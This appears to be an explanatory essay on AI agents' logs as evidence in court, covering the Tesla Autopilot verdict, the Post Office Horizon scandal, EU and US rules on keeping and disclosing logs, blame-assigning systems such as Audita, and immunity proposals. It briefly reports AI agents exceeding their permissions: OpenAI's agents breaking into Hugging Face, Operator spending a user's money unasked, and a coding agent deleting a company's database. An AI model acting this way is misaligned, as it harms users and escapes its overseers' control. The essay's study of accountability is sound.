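In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) gives Tesla's share of the compensation as $19.5 million for Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million. McGee had already settled separately.

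The result also depended on who was hurt. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* notes that most people killed in Autopilot crashes have been the drivers. In most American states, a driver who was 67% at fault would have recovered nothing from Tesla on the same evidence.

It is unclear how much the missing data influenced the jury. Tesla called the dispute an "irrelevant issue" when it asked for a new trial, but a person familiar with the company's thinking told Thadani and Siddiqui that the dispute probably had a significant effect. Jurors also heard about earlier crashes and Tesla's claims about Autopilot, either of which could explain the punitive damages.

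Tesla would have been in a better position if it had produced the snapshot in 2019, because it could have presented the video as evidence against McGee, which is how Smith described it at trial. By then, the jurors knew the other side had found it after Tesla said it had nothing. Tesla's control of the data let it delay the case for years, but it also made an arguably helpful recording look like something the company had hidden.

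Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, ruling that the evidence "more than supports" it. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit federal appeals court, where Washington Legal Foundation (2026) and other groups filed briefs supporting the company in July. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to reverse the verdict or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. That limit would be about $128 million if the court counted only Tesla's share of the compensation. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending.

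Future plaintiffs may find it harder to get crash data without the manufacturer's cooperation. The hacker told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla has tightened access to this data and that he could not extract it from a car that crashed today.

### On at impact, or on in the seconds before

Even a complete record can mislead if somebody reduces it to whether driver assistance was "on" at the moment of impact. Here is an invented record of a crash:

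| Seconds before impact | What the car recorded |
|---|---|
| 6.0 | System controls steering and speed |
| 3.0 | Driver presses accelerator; system still controls steering |
| 0.8 | System switches off and alerts driver |
| 0 | Impact; system off |

A company could truthfully report that the system was off when the car crashed, even though the system had been steering until 0.8 seconds earlier, too late for most drivers to do anything useful. In 2022 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, examined 16 crashes in which Teslas had hit emergency or road maintenance vehicles. On average, Autopilot had stopped controlling the car less than a second before the first impact.

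For this reason, crash statistics usually cover a period before the impact. Tesla's figures include crashes in which Autopilot switched off up to five seconds earlier, and NHTSA's reporting rule covers 30 seconds. At 62 mph, a car travels about 455 feet in five seconds and about half a mile in 30.

A long period, by contrast, can include crashes that the driver caused. If a driver turned the system off 20 seconds before a crash and then drove badly, the crash would still appear in NHTSA's reports. That is reasonable for deciding which crashes to examine, but it would be an unfair way to assign blame.

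A system can also be "on" while controlling only some of the driving. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports that a Tesla hit a house in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman. The NTSB found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down, which "overrode" Autopilot. Tesla made a similar argument about McGee. A fair record would therefore show who or what controlled the steering, speed and brakes at each moment, along with any warnings.

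The same problem arises when an AI agent hands a task back to a person. If a coding agent makes a harmful change and ends its session ten minutes before the website fails, the statement "agent inactive at time of outage" is accurate, but an investigator can learn almost nothing about the cause from it.

### Horizon

In 1999 the Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system from Fujitsu, in its branches. Self-employed subpostmasters ran many of these branches and had to cover any losses. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office often treated the subpostmaster as a thief.

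According to Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age*, courts convicted more than 700 subpostmasters between 2000 and 2015. In 2019 the High Court found that Horizon had bugs that could create false shortfalls, and that Fujitsu staff could change branch accounts remotely. Parliament overturned hundreds of the remaining convictions by statute in 2024.

The prosecutions depended on a rule that courts in England and Wales presume a computer was working properly unless there is evidence to the contrary. Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act required prosecutors to prove that a computer had been working properly before they could use its output. Solicitors Journal reports that the Post Office had argued for removing this requirement when the government's law reform body consulted on it. After the requirement was removed, the Post Office's prosecutors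 did not need to prove that Horizon was reliable.

Mason, in *The presumption that computers are reliable*, explains that a defendant needs little evidence to rebut the presumption, and that the party relying on the computer must then prove its reliability. But a defendant may be unable to get even that evidence. A subpostmaster could see the shortfall on the screen, while Fujitsu and the Post Office held the records of Horizon's faults.

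The presumption also does not account for how cases reach court. Suppose 14,000 branches balance their accounts every month, and the system creates a false shortfall once in every 10,000 balances. It would be right 99.99% of the time but still produce about 17 false shortfalls a year. If ten subpostmasters a year also steal money, 17 of the 27 people accused, or 63%, are innocent. A court that convicted because the system is nearly always right would convict all 27.

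An AI agent's log could also wrongly implicate an employee. Suppose the online shop accuses staff member 12 of approving refunds for friends, but a fault in the approval screen had recorded other people's clicks under that employee's number. Digital signatures would not expose the error. The employee would need evidence of the fault, and the shop and its software supplier would have most of that evidence.

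### The presumption today

Governments have defended the presumption mainly on practical grounds. In a speech in Parallel Parliament's *All 1 Baroness Kidron contributions to the Victims and Courts Bill 2024-26*, Baroness Kidron quoted ministers from successive governments who warned that changing it would delay trials, because almost every criminal case involves some computer evidence. This concern is fair, since a court should not need an engineer to confirm that a phone recorded the time of a text message correctly.

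The concern is much weaker when a complex system's output is the main evidence of a crime. A court could keep the presumption for simple devices but require a prosecutor who relies on such a system to disclose its known faults, its recent changes and who can alter its records.

The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) asked for views on the rule in January 2025. A year later the rule had not changed, and members of the House of Lords tried to bring back a version of section 69 through the Victims and Courts Bill. In the March debate, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), Lord Arbuthnot said he believed the minister would deal with the problem through the Criminal Procedure Rules instead. Those rules could make prosecutors disclose more, but they probably could not abolish a common-law presumption,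 which appears to remain in force.

In the same debate, Kidron asked how people could challenge a faulty record without proper access to the system that produced it, according to Parallel Parliament. Lord Beamish described another case, in which the Post Office was opposing an appeal against a conviction involving Capture, the accounting software that some branches used before Horizon. The woman convicted had died, and her elderly husband was still waiting for the result.

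### European duties to keep logs

The EU's AI Act has rules on logs, but they do not yet apply. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Articles 19 and 26(6) require providers and deployers, respectively, to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly on data protection, provides otherwise.

These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

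ComplexDiscovery's *When the agent becomes a witness* (2026) notes that a right to an explanation of certain AI decisions took effect on 2 August 2026. Because of the delay, deployers do not have to keep the logs that could support an explanation until 16 months later. The right may have little effect before then anyway, because the rules that define a high-risk system are also on hold.

The duties will have large gaps even after they start. A high-risk system already in use on the starting date is exempt unless its design later changes significantly, although public authorities' systems must comply by August 2030. Most of the agents in earlier examples would also fall outside the high-risk categories, almost certainly including the shop's refund agent and the coding agent that deleted PocketOS's database, and possibly the pharmacy's agent.

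Six months is also a short time for someone who needs the log as evidence. Under the EU's new product liability rules, an injured person has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is responsible. If the pharmacy deleted its log after six months, a patient who discovered the cause of an illness in the seventh month could still sue, but the log would be gone.

Injured people have no right under these articles to see the logs and have to rely on the rules for lawsuits instead. Authorities have more power. Under the Omnibus, the European Commission's AI Office can order companies it supervises to keep any data it needs to check their compliance. Its remit includes systems whose provider also built the underlying model.

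### Disclosure and presumptions of defect

The new Product Liability Directive covers products that a company places on the market or puts into service after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 directive, which has none of the new rules on evidence.

Under Article 9, a claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and it must protect trade secrets. It can also require the defendant to present the evidence in a form that people can easily understand, which is useful when the evidence is a very long log. The defendant can also ask for the claimant's evidence.

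Article 10 starts from the ordinary rule that the claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. A court must nevertheless presume that the product was defective in any of these situations:

- the defendant failed to disclose evidence under Article 9
- the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage
- the product obviously malfunctioned in normal use

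If the product is defective and the damage is of a kind that such a defect typically causes, the court must also presume that the defect caused the damage. For complicated products, if the claimant faces excessive difficulty in proving the defect or the causal link despite disclosure, the court must presume it as long as the claimant shows that it is likely. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

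The directive's main limit is whom it covers. It lets people sue manufacturers, including software developers, over injuries, damaged private property and lost private data. It does not cover business data, so PocketOS could not sue under it. A deployer is liable only if it counts as a manufacturer, for example by building the agent for its own use or substantially modifying it.

The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 that would have helped people sue deployers for negligence. A court could have ordered a company to preserve and disclose evidence about a high-risk AI system, and presumed the company had been careless if it refused. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement, and it did so later that year. Negligence claims against deployers therefore still depend on each country's rules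 of evidence.

### Lost evidence in American federal courts

Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure covers electronic information that a party should have kept for a current or expected lawsuit. It applies only if the party lost the information by failing to take reasonable steps to keep it, and if nobody can restore or replace it.

If the loss of information harms the other side's case, the judge can order measures to repair that harm, such as letting the jury hear evidence about the loss. Harsher sanctions require a finding that the party that lost the information intended to deprive the other side of it. The judge can then tell jurors to presume that the information was unfavourable to that party, or decide the whole case against it.

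The snapshot in *Benavides* had survived, so the plaintiffs did not need a presumption about its contents. But the case shows how hard it can be to prove intent. The plaintiffs' lawyers had evidence of an automatic upload and a probable deletion, as well as testimony Tesla later withdrew, and the judge still did not find intent. If the highway patrol had thrown the computers away, the plaintiffs would have had neither the video nor, without a finding of intent, a jury instruction that it was unfavourable to Tesla.

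People who expect a dispute can send a letter demanding that records be preserved, which makes a later excuse for missing records less plausible. Fifteen states, including Texas, Florida and Alaska, sent OpenAI such a letter after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* (2026) says the letter told the company to immediately preserve all potentially relevant documents, data and communications. The states also demanded protection for employees who report wrongdoing.

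OpenAI could hardly claim after receiving the letter that it did not expect legal action, even though the letter is not a court order. It is less clear what OpenAI should preserve, but transcripts are the minimum. The deactivated model behind most of the agents is at least as important to keep, because a later investigator might be allowed to run it.

### When the pharmacy's log is missing

Suppose the pharmacy's accident happens in an EU country in 2029, with an agent that its developer began selling in 2028, and there is no log for that morning. A patient sues the developer under the Product Liability Directive. The prescription and the label on the medicine would probably make the claim plausible, so the court could order the developer to disclose the evidence it has.

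If the developer has the log and refuses to produce it, the court must presume that the agent was defective, whatever the developer's reason. The court would probably also presume that the defect caused the wrong dose, because that is the kind of harm a defect in a prescription agent would typically cause. The developer could respond with evidence that its agent waits for live records by default and that the pharmacy had changed this setting. If the court accepted that evidence, the patient would have to bring an ordinary negligence claim against the pharmacy.

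Suppose a patient sues a similar pharmacy in an American federal court. The judge would first ask when the pharmacy should have expected a lawsuit. If the pharmacy deletes all logs after 30 days and the first complaint arrived on day 45, it did nothing wrong under Rule 37(e), and the patient would have to prove negligence without the log. The table compares how the two regimes treat a missing log, depending on why it is missing.

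| Why the log is missing | EU product claim against the developer | US federal claim against the pharmacy |
|---|---|---|
| The agent never made one | The court presumes a defect if the law required logging | No penalty under Rule 37(e), since nobody lost anything |
| Routine deletion before anyone expected a claim | Probably no automatic presumption, but the patient can point to excessive difficulty | No penalty |
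| Careless deletion after a complaint | Unsettled; a court might treat it as a failure to disclose | Measures to repair the harm to the patient's case |
| Deliberate deletion to hide the evidence | A strong case for presuming a defect | The jury may presume the log was unfavourable, or the patient may win outright |
| The company has it but ignores a court order | The court presumes a defect | Penalties under a separate part of Rule 37 |

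The directive's preamble supports the entry about missing logging, since it lists a product without legally required logging as an example of breaking a safety requirement. But this will help only when a law requires the agent to keep logs. The entries on deletion are less certain because Article 9 covers evidence "at the disposal" of the defendant, and it is unclear how courts will treat evidence that a company once had. If only the pharmacy ever held the log, it would be unfair to presume anything against the developer for not producing it.

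The American rule is more lenient toward honest mistakes, but it also gives companies a reason to delete logs early. A company that sets a 30-day retention period before any dispute arises can lose the evidence most damaging to it without penalty. English judges can sometimes infer negligence when records are missing, as they did in *Henderson* when a lorry's owners could not produce its history. California's AB 316 stops a company from blaming its agent, but it does not require the company to keep the log.

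ComplexDiscovery's tutorial includes an invented debate between a student and a tutor about the claim that an agent's log is the "first draft of its operator's defense". The student argues that people who decide how long to keep logs have often heard how much it costs to disclose them in lawsuits. The tutor accepts that somebody designs every log but rejects the assumption that they do so to protect the company. They end by recommending that people ask for the log's design as well as its contents. For the pharmacy, this means its logging settings, its deletion policy and any record of who chose to keep logs for 30 days and why. The 30-day period would look innocent if it dated from the agent's launch, but not if somebody shortened it a week after the alert on 19 May.

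### Getting a machine's record into an American court

A party that has a log must still persuade a court to admit it. In American federal courts, Rule 901(b)(9) lets a party authenticate a record (show that it is what the party claims) by describing the system that made it and showing that the system produces accurate results. Unlike in England, the party relying on the record must offer some evidence that the system is accurate, though often not much.

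*On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* discusses a criticism that this rule confuses authenticity with reliability. Horizon's accounts were authentic in that they came from Horizon. The essay also reports a warning to the evidence rules' drafting committee that repeal could complicate the use of simple machine records.

The committee has proposed a new Rule 707 for machine-generated evidence. According to Law360, it would apply when a party offers such evidence without an expert and the evidence would count as expert testimony if a person gave it. The judge could admit the evidence only if it met the standards for expert testimony, including sufficient data and reliable methods. The rule would exempt basic scientific instruments.

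The proposal has stalled, and no such rule is in force. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026) records two hearings and more than 70 written comments. Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that in June 2026 the committee above the Advisory Committee sent the rule back for revision and further study. The American Bar Association called the rule redundant. LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reported plans for a small conference on the draft that autumn.

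Rule 707 would probably make little difference to an ordinary agent's log. An entry such as "Lookup refused at 09:04:11" records an event, and no expert would need to give an opinion about it. The rule would matter more if a company had an AI model read two million log entries and offered as evidence the model's conclusion that the rate limit had caused the harm. METR relied on a model to analyse transcripts in its OpenAI inquiry and reported that the model made mistakes. A court should be at least as careful with such an analysis as with a human expert's, and Rule 707 would require that even if the company called no expert.

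### The case for deleting logs

Keeping every log would prevent missing records, but the main objection is that agents' logs are full of other people's private information. The pharmacy's log for a single morning could show which medicines 2,000 people take. Keeping it for ten years would help a few of them prove a claim, but it would expose all of them to thieves, curious employees and later uses they never agreed to.

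European data protection law requires organisations to collect only the personal data they need and to keep it only as long as necessary. It lets them keep data for legal claims, but that hardly justifies storing every patient's history in case someone sues.

A copyright case against OpenAI shows the problem with preserving too much. In May 2025 a federal judge ordered the company to keep ChatGPT outputs that it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations that users with no part in the lawsuit had chosen to delete. According to ComplexDiscovery, the parties later negotiated a narrower arrangement that replaced this order. The publishers and authors suing OpenAI had a legitimate need for evidence of how people used ChatGPT, but a sample could meet much of it.

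Much of the conflict disappears if a company sets a different period for each kind of record. The records that best show who made a design choice usually contain the least private information. The pharmacy could use periods like these:

| Record | Private information in it | How long to keep it |
|---|---|---|
| Settings, permissions and who changed them | Names of a few staff | While the agent is in use, and until the time for claims has passed |
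| Tool calls and results, with code numbers in place of patients' names | Some, if a separate list can link the codes to patients | Until the time for claims has passed |
| Prescriptions, full prompts and chains of thought | Patients' health | Six months, or longer if somebody reports harm |
| How long each employee took to approve an action | Employees' performance | Six months, with access only for disputes |

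This would not protect a patient who discovers the harm after the full prescriptions are gone. The patient would still have the tool calls, including the age of the record the agent used if the pharmacy logged it, and would probably have the medicine's label or a doctor's notes. A company has a much weaker privacy argument for deleting its settings after six months, because the settings reveal almost nothing about patients.

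Privacy law can also help injured people get evidence. In the EU and the UK, people can ask an organisation for a copy of the personal data it holds about them. This is normally free, and the organisation usually has a month to reply. Each of the pharmacy's 28 patients could request the entries about their own order without going to court. The request would not cover the settings, or the head of IT's reasons for refusing to pay for more lookups.

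## When a record of good conduct clears a deployer, and when it only shields one

The pharmacy's patients may obtain its log and find that it supports the pharmacy. This need not mean the log is misleading, since a company that took care should be able to prove it. Exculpatory evidence shows that a party took reasonable care or did not cause the harm, whereas a liability shield protects even a careless party. To tell them apart, a court can ask how likely a careless company would be to have the same record.

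Suppose half of all pharmacies that use agents are careful, and that 95% of the careful ones and 90% of the careless ones have a written safety policy. Learning that a pharmacy has such a policy raises the chance that it is careful from 50% to only 51% (0.95/(0.95 + 0.90)). Now suppose 60% of careful pharmacies, but only 5% of careless ones, have records of testing their agent in a simulated surge and fixing what went wrong. Those records raise the chance from 50% to 92%. If a court gives the policy as much weight as the test records, a careless pharmacy can use its policy to avoid responsibility for harm.

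### Hard cases

Employers' disciplinary and complaint procedures raised the same problem long before AI agents. *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) describes *Schartz v. Unified School District No. 512* (1997), in which a teacher claimed that the school district had forced him to retire because of his age. The district replied that students had complained about his obscene and abusive speech, and that it had followed its disciplinary procedure of warnings, a last-chance notice and then dismissal.

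The district's record was exculpatory, not just a shield, even though the district had written the procedure, run it and won with it. The court examined the teacher's complaints about how the district had applied the procedure and found that it had followed the steps adequately. If the district had skipped the warnings, the same procedure would have counted against it.

In *Leopold v. Baccarat* (2000), by contrast, the employer's anti-harassment policy protected it in court but gave the employee no safe way to complain. The policy included a complaint procedure, which she had not used before going to the federal regulator. However, it told her to complain to her immediate supervisor, the man she was accusing, and did not promise to protect her from retaliation. The court accepted the policy anyway, observing that "any reasonable policy will do".

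Suppose an outside auditor tests a pharmacy's agent in January with up to 100 requests a minute and certifies it as safe. In June, requests reach 200 a minute and patients get the wrong doses. The certificate is good evidence of care if the auditor chose the limit after studying several years of orders, but it is merely a shield if the pharmacy asked for that limit because it knew the agent made errors at higher rates. The certificate's wording would be the same in both cases, so a court would need to see the correspondence between the pharmacy and the auditor.

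### Protecting a computer from false accusations

Computer scientists have tried to guarantee that a well-behaved computer can always be cleared. *PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) presents software for networks whose computers belong to different owners. Each computer keeps a tamper-evident log of the messages it sends and receives. The sender and receiver both sign for every message, so nobody can forge one in another's name. Other computers, acting as witnesses, feed the logged inputs into a clean copy of the program that the computer should be running, and any mismatch between the results and what it actually sent proves a fault.

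The guarantee is that no correctly behaving computer exposes another correctly behaving computer as faulty. If one is suspected of not replying, it can clear itself by replying. This depends on programs that always give the same output for the same inputs and on signatures that nobody can forge.

"Correctly" only means that the computer followed its rules. Haeberlen and colleagues give the example of a shared storage network in which users declare how much space they will contribute. If the rules allow zero, the software cannot detect a fault in someone who takes space and gives none. A replay would also clear the pharmacy's agent, because it was following its rules when it used yesterday's copy.

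### Responsibility among several agents

*Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) extends this protection to harms that several agents cause together. In its system, also called Audita, participants such as agents, robot controllers and human supervisors sign their messages and list the earlier messages they are acting on. After a harm, the system identifies who helped cause it and, separately, who broke a duty, meaning a rule that somebody had registered for that participant in advance.

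It scores each participant's part in causing the harm as

ρ = 1 / (|X| + |W|)

X is a minimal set of messages or omissions that, if changed, would have prevented the harm. W is the set of other messages that the calculation has to hold fixed for that change to prevent the harm. Suppose two agents each order a robot arm to start, and either order alone would have injured a worker. Cancelling one order would not have prevented the injury, so X contains both, W is empty, and each agent scores 1/2. These scores are not shares of the blame and need not add up to 1.

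The main theorem is that Audita finds a participant culpable only if the record shows that participant breaking one of its own duties. A participant that kept to its duties therefore can't be found culpable, even if all the others conspire against it, but they can still make it a cause of the harm. For example, an attacker's agent could behave well until it receives a harmless message from the victim, then issue a dangerous command and cite that message as the reason. When Du and Chen staged attacks of this kind in 600 simulated incidents, the victim's causal score reached 1 every time, but Audita never found the victim culpable.

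The guarantees rest on three assumptions:

- Investigators can rerun the whole system and get exactly the same results.
- Participants influence one another only through the recorded channel.
- Nobody steals a signing key.

The requirement for exact reruns is hard to meet. A deployer that uses a model hosted by another company can usually offer only statistical evidence from repeated runs. Influence can also occur outside the recorded channel. When the researchers moved 31% of the coordination outside that channel, Audita missed some of the responsibility, although it still assigned none of it wrongly.

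Audita also limits what a guilty party can gain by destroying evidence. It lists each missing message with its author and reports a range of possible scores. The top of that range never falls below the score that the full record supported, so a culprit who deletes messages can create doubt but cannot obtain a finding of innocence.

A well-behaved deployer may need protection from careless readers of its log. In 300 simulated accidents that were nobody's fault, Audita assigned no blame. Language models given the same incidents named a culprit in every run, even though their instructions allowed them to answer "NONE". The physical accidents were all simulated, and the test on live agents used school mathematics problems, so the results may not apply to a working pharmacy or factory.

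### What the theorem leaves out

An agent can keep to every duty, reason consistently and still give a wrong answer that hurts somebody. Du and Chen prove that no test based only on recorded conduct can both clear everyone who kept to their duties and catch every harmful wrong answer. A finding that nobody broke a duty therefore doesn't rule out a serious failure.

The result also depends heavily on who writes the duties. When the researchers kept the causal facts the same and changed only the registered duties, the finding of culpability changed in 69.8% of incidents. For example, the pharmacy's agent is innocent if the pharmacy registers the duty "use yesterday's copy above the limit", but the same conduct is a breach if it registers "never fill an order from a record more than 12 hours old".

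Audita can assign blame for inaction, such as a supervisor's failure to order a required halt, but only if someone registered the duty to order it. The pharmacy decided to let an agent fill prescriptions before the first message was sent, so the theorem doesn't apply to that decision unless someone registered a duty that covered it. Du and Chen offer Audita's findings as evidence for courts and insurers, and leave it to them to divide legal liability.

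### How courts came to accept employers' procedures

The best evidence that records can merely shield an organisation comes from research led by Lauren Edelman, a scholar of law and sociology. In *When Organizations Rule*, Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011) analysed a random sample of 1,024 American federal court opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999. They looked for deference, in which a judge treated a formal procedure as a sign that the employer had not discriminated, without properly examining whether the procedure worked.

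Deference became more common over time. In the trial courts, it occurred in 20 to 30% of opinions in the 1970s and 1980s and in more than 35% by 1999. In the appeal courts, it rose from none before 1980 to almost 30% by the mid-1990s. Edelman's explanation is that discrimination law was vague about what employers had to do, so they created policies and complaint procedures to show that they were complying. As these spread, lawyers and judges came to equate them with compliance, so employers in effect helped to define the law that was supposed to regulate them.

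Krieger and colleagues used the same sample to study who won. Each procedure that a judge accepted without scrutiny was associated with a fall of about two-thirds in the employee's odds of winning anything. That would lower an employee's chance from 43%, the sample average, to about 20%. Each procedure that a judge had examined and found adequate was associated with a fall of about 70%, so an unexamined procedure helped an employer almost as much as one found adequate.

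These figures do not prove that deference caused employers to win. A judge might decide for the employer on other grounds and mention the procedure afterwards. The researchers doubt that this explains everything, because the pattern was even stronger among liberal judges, who were otherwise more favourable to employees. It also held when employers asked to win without a trial, when judges must not draw inferences against the employee. Judges may also have skipped the scrutiny when employees had not challenged the procedure, and those employees may have had weaker cases.

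Part of this probably applies to AI agents. According to *When Organizations Rule*, judges were most likely to defer when employees lacked clout and when the judges had to rule on something about the employer that they could not observe. Patients suing a pharmacy may also lack clout, and no judge can observe how a language model arrived at an answer.

But a logged tool call records a particular event, unlike an anti-harassment policy, which is a general promise. Courts should find it easier to check whether the agent used an old prescription than whether a manager had a discriminatory motive. The danger is greater with entries such as "human approval obtained" or "annual audit passed", which resemble the employers' procedures. Edelman's data also come from one area of American law and end in 1999, so they can only suggest what courts will do with agents' logs.

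### Auditing as ritual

Power's *The Audit Society* examines the spread of auditing in Britain and North America since the early 1980s, from company accounts to hospitals, teaching and the environment. He worries that organisations reshape themselves so that auditors can check them, and that following a procedure can then matter more than its purpose.

Power (2019) later tried to explain why auditing keeps growing despite such criticism. In *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society*, he argues that the routine work of producing an audit trail changes the people who do it. They come to treat the recorded figures as plain facts and extend the trail to new parts of their work, even if they know the trail distorts what they do.

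Suppose the pharmacy requires its engineers to give a reason whenever they close an alert. They soon learn that "No complaints received" always passes review, so they enter it every time. An auditor would find a reason in every entry, although nobody had investigated any of the alerts. Requiring a longer reason might only produce longer versions of the same answer.

Power does not think auditing has to end this way. A record can also make an organisation pay attention to something it values but would otherwise neglect. If the pharmacy logs the age of every prescription record, a manager can watch that number, and somebody can ask why if it rises.

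In *Twenty-five years of the audit society* (2024), Power discusses his critics' complaints that he relied too much on Britain, chose cases where auditing had already had the effects he described, and offered no mechanism. His model of the audit trail supplies a mechanism, but cases chosen that way cannot show how often records become rituals. Agents' logs may be less likely to become rituals than a hospital's paperwork because software fills in most of the fields. The risk is highest in the fields people complete, such as reasons and approvals.

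### Immunity in return for audits

Some legislators would go further and give companies legal protection in return for audits or documentation. Haykel (2025) examines two such bills in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, a report for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. Both bills were still proposals when he wrote in August 2025.

| | California's SB 813 | The federal RISE Act |
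|---|---|---|
| What a developer must do | Pass audits by a private body licensed by the state's attorney general | Publish detailed documentation, including the product's limits and known failures |
| What it gets | A defence to claims for personal injury or property damage | Immunity for errors when licensed professionals, such as doctors, use its product |
| How it can lose protection | The private body suspends or revokes its certificate | It stops meeting its disclosure duties, or acts recklessly or fraudulently |

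Supporters of these bargains argue that fear of lawsuits makes companies secretive. A protected developer has less reason to hide what it knows, so auditors and customers could learn of a danger before it hurts anyone.

Haykel objects that the private auditors would depend on developers for income and might compete by being lenient. The attorney general could revoke an auditor's licence, he says, but might lack the expertise to know when. He adds that an audit could be out of date within weeks, and that the most dangerous developers might not volunteer for one. He also doubts that the science is ready. In 2025, OpenAI's agent Operator spent $31.43 of a reporter's money on groceries without permission, despite safeguards OpenAI had built to prevent this.

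The RISE Act would also leave licensed professionals fully responsible for the advice and decisions they based on the product. Sometimes that is fair, since a doctor can question an odd recommendation. But a doctor who has 12 seconds to check each recommendation could become a moral crumple zone, blamed for errors they had little chance to catch while the law gives the developer immunity.

The RISE Act goes beyond treating records as evidence. A developer could describe a defect accurately, leave it in place and keep its immunity, as long as a court did not consider this reckless. California's AB 316 is closer to treating records as evidence that can clear a company, since a company can still use its audits and logs to argue that it took reasonable care. H.R. 9477, the House bill on incident reporting, would not make developers immune either.

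Haykel suggests narrower kinds of protection. A law could cap a certified developer's damages, but this would weaken the developer's reason to be careful. Suppose a precaution costs £60,000 and would prevent £140,000 of harm. It is worth buying if the developer is liable for all the harm, but not if the law caps damages at £50,000. The law could instead protect the developer only from claims by customers who had signed a contract with it. The pharmacy then couldn't sue the developer, but the pharmacy's patients still could.

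He also proposes shifting the burden of proof. If a patient showed that the harm came from an agent's departure from published good practice, the court would presume the developer liable. The developer could use its records to prove that it had followed the relevant standards or, if there were none, that it had maintained reasonable safeguards. This would reward careful developers for keeping records without protecting careless ones, but it would work poorly until the industry agrees on what good practice is.

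### A firm deciding how much to log

A small model shows how these rules could change what a firm records. Let *p* be the chance of an accident in a year, *D* the compensation at stake, *c* the yearly cost of a full log, *q* the chance that a full log would clear the firm, and *w* the chance that the victims win if there is no log. The firm's expected yearly costs are then:

- with a full log: *c* + *p*(1 − *q*)*D*
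- with no log: *pwD*

Suppose an accident has a 10% chance of happening each year, the compensation is £140,000 and a full log costs £2,000. Without a log, the victims have a 30% chance of winning under the ordinary burden of proof. If the court presumes that a missing log would have counted against the firm, the victims' chance rises to 80%.

| Firm's choice | Careful firm (*q* = 90%) | Average firm (*q* = 50%) | Careless firm (*q* = 20%) |
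|---|---|---|---|
| Full log | £3,400 | £9,000 | £13,200 |
| No log, ordinary burden of proof | £4,200 | £4,200 | £4,200 |
| No log, presumption against the firm | £11,200 | £11,200 | £11,200 |

Under the ordinary burden of proof, only the careful firm keeps a log. With the presumption, the average firm keeps one too. The careless firm would still keep one only if the victims' chance of winning without a log rose above about 94%.

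However, the careless firm could also start taking precautions. If these cost £3,600 a year and the firm kept a full log, it would pay £7,000 in total, even if accidents remained just as common. That is more than the £4,200 it pays under the ordinary burden of proof but less than the £11,200 it pays under the presumption, so the presumption gives it a reason to take precautions as well as to record them.

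Suppose instead that any firm that keeps a full log and passes a £1,000 audit is immune, whatever the log contains. Every firm can then limit its costs to £3,000 and will keep a log. But the careless firm would save nothing by spending £3,600 on precautions, so the law would get the records without the care they were supposed to prove, and the firm's victims would get no compensation.

A presumption can also be unfair to a careful firm. If a fire destroys its log, its victims have an 80% chance of winning, even though the log would have cleared the firm 90% of the time. Courts can reduce this unfairness by letting the firm rely on other evidence, such as backups, test results or its suppliers' records.

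Firms can also choose to log only what helps them. Suppose a partial log costs £1,000, records every approval but no changes to settings, and leaves the victims with a 20% chance of winning. The firm's total cost would be £3,800 a year, and for the average and careless firms this is cheaper than keeping either a full log or none. A presumption that applied only when the whole log was missing would not change their choice. If it also applied to missing fields, such as who set the pharmacy's lookup limit, the total cost with a partial log would be £12,200, and the careless firm would do better to take precautions and keep a full log. Courts would then need to know which fields a reasonable deployer keeps, and the draft international standard on logging does not specify this.
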